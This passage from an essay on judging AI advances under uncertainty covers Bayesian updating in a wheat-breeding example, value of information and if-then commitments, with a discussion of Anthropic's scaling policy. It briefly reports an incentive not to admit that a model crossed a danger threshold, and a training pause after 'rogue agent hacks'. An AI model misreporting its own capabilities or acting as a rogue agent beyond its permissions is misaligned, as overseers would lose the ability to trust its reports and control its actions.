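Writing the cases down also shows which probability most needs careful estimation. If the outsider raised the probability that the choice of crosses is the bottleneck from 0.2 to 0.3, and shrank the other two in proportion, the average gain would go from 22.5% to about 32%. Moving 0.1 from approval to field trials would add only half a percentage point. The average therefore depends much more on whether the choice of crosses is the bottleneck than on which of the other steps is.

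A list like this leaves out any limit the outsider has not thought of. Farmers might not want new varieties, for example, which would make demand the limit. It is sensible to keep some probability, perhaps a tenth, for unlisted limits.

### Change the probabilities when evidence arrives

The outsider now learns that, before the AI system appeared, breeders already had promising plants waiting for places in field trials. Such a queue is much more likely if the choice of crosses was not the bottleneck (say, a probability of 0.8) than if it was (0.2).

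The probability that the choice of crosses is the bottleneck and the outsider sees a queue is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The probability that something else is the bottleneck and the outsider sees a queue is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Given the queue, the chance that the choice of crosses is the bottleneck is 0.04 divided by their sum, 0.68, which is about 0.06. If the queue is equally likely in the other two cases, the average gain falls from 22.5% to about 9%.

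If there had been no queue, the same reasoning would have raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.5. Before looking, an outsider should work out how each possible result would change the estimate. If neither would change it much, looking is of little use.

A queue at the field trials that appears only after the AI system's launch may be a sign of success, because a queue would form there if the system had removed the bottleneck. A breeder's complaint about the same queue should hardly change the estimate, because it is not independent evidence.

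The base rate can matter more than an impressive result. Ioannidis gives the example of a field in which one treatment works for every ten that don't. If a small trial has only a 20% chance of detecting a treatment that works, a statistically significant result from it has just a 28% chance of being true, even if the research is unbiased. Someone who starts from the announcement and ignores the base rate will often overestimate a result in this way.

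### Is it worth finding out first?

More evidence is worth having only if it could change a decision. *The Value of Information in War*, an essay on decision analysis, credits Ronald Howard with working out in 1966 how to calculate the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a question is answered first.

Suppose an AI advance creates a danger with probability 0.2. Preparing costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. Doing nothing loses 20 on average, so it is better to prepare. But someone who could first learn whether the danger was real would prepare only if it was, and would pay 2 on average instead of 10. Learning this first is therefore worth up to 8.

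| Probability that the danger is real | Best choice without more information | Most that a certain answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Don't prepare | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | Don't prepare | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | Either | 9 |
| 0.2 | Prepare | 8 |
| 0.5 | Prepare | 5 |
| 0.9 | Prepare | 1 |

The answer is most useful at 0.1, where the two choices are equally good. At 0.9, a study would almost certainly confirm a decision people should already have made.

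Most evidence does not provide certainty. Suppose investigators can look for a sign as reliable as the breeders' queue. It appears in 80% of cases without danger and 20% of cases with it. If they see the sign, the probability of danger falls to about 0.06 and they can skip the preparation. If they don't, it rises to 0.5 and they prepare. The average loss, including from dangers they miss, is 7.2 instead of 10. Looking for the sign therefore reduces the average loss by 2.8, about a third of the reduction that certainty would bring.

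The answer also has to come in time. Even if a study were free and conclusive, it would be better to prepare at once than to wait for the result if a real danger had more than about a 44% chance of striking before the study ended. Anthropic (2026) describes a version of this problem. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models raised biological risks, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

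A government can usually prepare in part while the study runs. If the first tenth of the preparation, such as signing a contract with a supplier or training a team, would save most of the time lost by waiting, the government can pay for that part now and decide on the rest later.

### Irreversible harm and false alarms

In the example, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, which is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it prevents. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, a probability above 0.1% would be enough. This is the best argument for acting early on a possible catastrophe. People who prepare for an epidemic that never comes have wasted money but can stop, while deaths caused by failing to prepare for one that does come are irreversible.

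The argument is stronger when there is little time to act. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei's proposal to start with laws that make AI companies disclose more, then use the evidence to write stricter laws. Amodei himself estimated at the time that powerful AI was one or two years away, and governments rarely complete even one round of legislation that quickly.

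The opposing argument starts from the same arithmetic. If a large enough imagined loss justifies action at any probability, then anyone with a frightening story can demand action, and there are many such stories. Preparation can also do permanent harm. If a precaution delays a good medicine by a year, the deaths of patients who needed it are as permanent as deaths in an epidemic. Laws are also hard to undo, and Amodei warned that very detailed ones could become "safety theater".

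False alarms also make people stop listening. Suppose each one leads a tenth of those still listening to ignore later warnings, and preparation works only for those who heed them. After five false alarms, 59% are still listening, so spending 10 prevents a loss of 59 instead of 100. The danger now has to be 17% likely before preparing is worthwhile, instead of 10%. The tenth is an invented figure, and the real one probably varies a great deal, but anyone who expects to give many warnings should allow for this effect.

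Both arguments are sound, and which one to follow depends on the measure. An easy, reversible step, such as keeping a list of laboratories that could make a vaccine, makes sense even when the probability of a loss is low. A burdensome step that is hard to reverse, such as banning a whole line of research, is justified only if the loss is much more likely or much larger.

Stating a warning as a probability protects the person who gives it. If someone rates 50 dangers at 20% each, about 40 should come to nothing. If ten come true, the forecaster has done well, although a critic could list 40 false alarms. If none do, the forecaster was too worried. Nobody can check warnings this way if they say only that something "could" happen.

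### Agree in advance on what would change the decision

People who disagree about whether a danger is near may still agree on what to do if it arrives. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises that require a developer to have certain protections in place if its AI model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. Someone who expects the ability next year will expect the promise to bring protections soon, while someone who thinks the ability will never arrive will expect the promise to require little more than testing.

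Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. He assumes a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no real expertise. The condition is met if a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing such a weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six abilities that could serve as conditions.

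Governments could do something similar. The news site Transformer describes a proposal by well-known researchers for a plan that matches possible conditions, such as a new ability or a proven harm, with responses.

The hard part is telling whether the condition has been met. Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers mostly use quick tests that are easier than the task they worry about. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may be past it or still well short of it.

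Anthropic ran into this difficulty. It published the first such policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also drew on them. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. But once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and it had no strong evidence that the risk was high. It applied stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but found that this uncertainty gave it only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

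In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. It argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also dropped the commitment because the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered very burdensome measures.

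Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. They still conclude that being honest is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have followed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers that the company drop a commitment openly rather than quietly evade it, but says it now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would not keep companies from large commercial opportunities for long. He later led the work on the new policy, and his 2024 paper discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

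The company has since held back anyway. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a pause in some training in September. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). So a company may pause without having promised to, but outsiders could not have predicted these pauses from a published rule and can't tell what would trigger the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei now asks for laws that would require risk assessments and limit the speed of AI development, which would take some of these decisions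 away from companies.

Anyone who has to act on an uncertain judgement can use the same device and avoid some of these problems. People with no stake in the answer should be able to observe the condition, and the response should be one that the person making the promise has the means to carry out. There should also be a rule for unclear evidence, which Anthropic lacked. For example, a seed merchant might decide to build the second warehouse if the wait for field trials falls below one season by March 2028, and to use the median estimate of ten breeders if nobody publishes the waiting time.

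The condition can be about something other than AI. For example, a government that follows Narayanan's suggestion to screen orders for dangerous materials could promise to tighten its rules on AI models if an audit finds that suppliers are not checking their customers.

### A model judgement

A judgement about an advance can be short. For the wheat system, the evidence of a queue put the chance that the choice of crosses was the bottleneck at about 6%. Rounding that up to 10% leaves some room for possibilities that the outsider left off the list. The outsider could then write:

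> By the end of 2031, this system will probably have raised the number of new wheat varieties approved each year by less than a tenth. Breeders already had more promising plants than places in field trials, so trials are the most likely limit, followed by approval. There is about a 10% chance that approvals will rise by half or more. That chance would rise if the wait for trial places shrank or regulators accepted shorter trials, and fall if the wait were just as long in two years.
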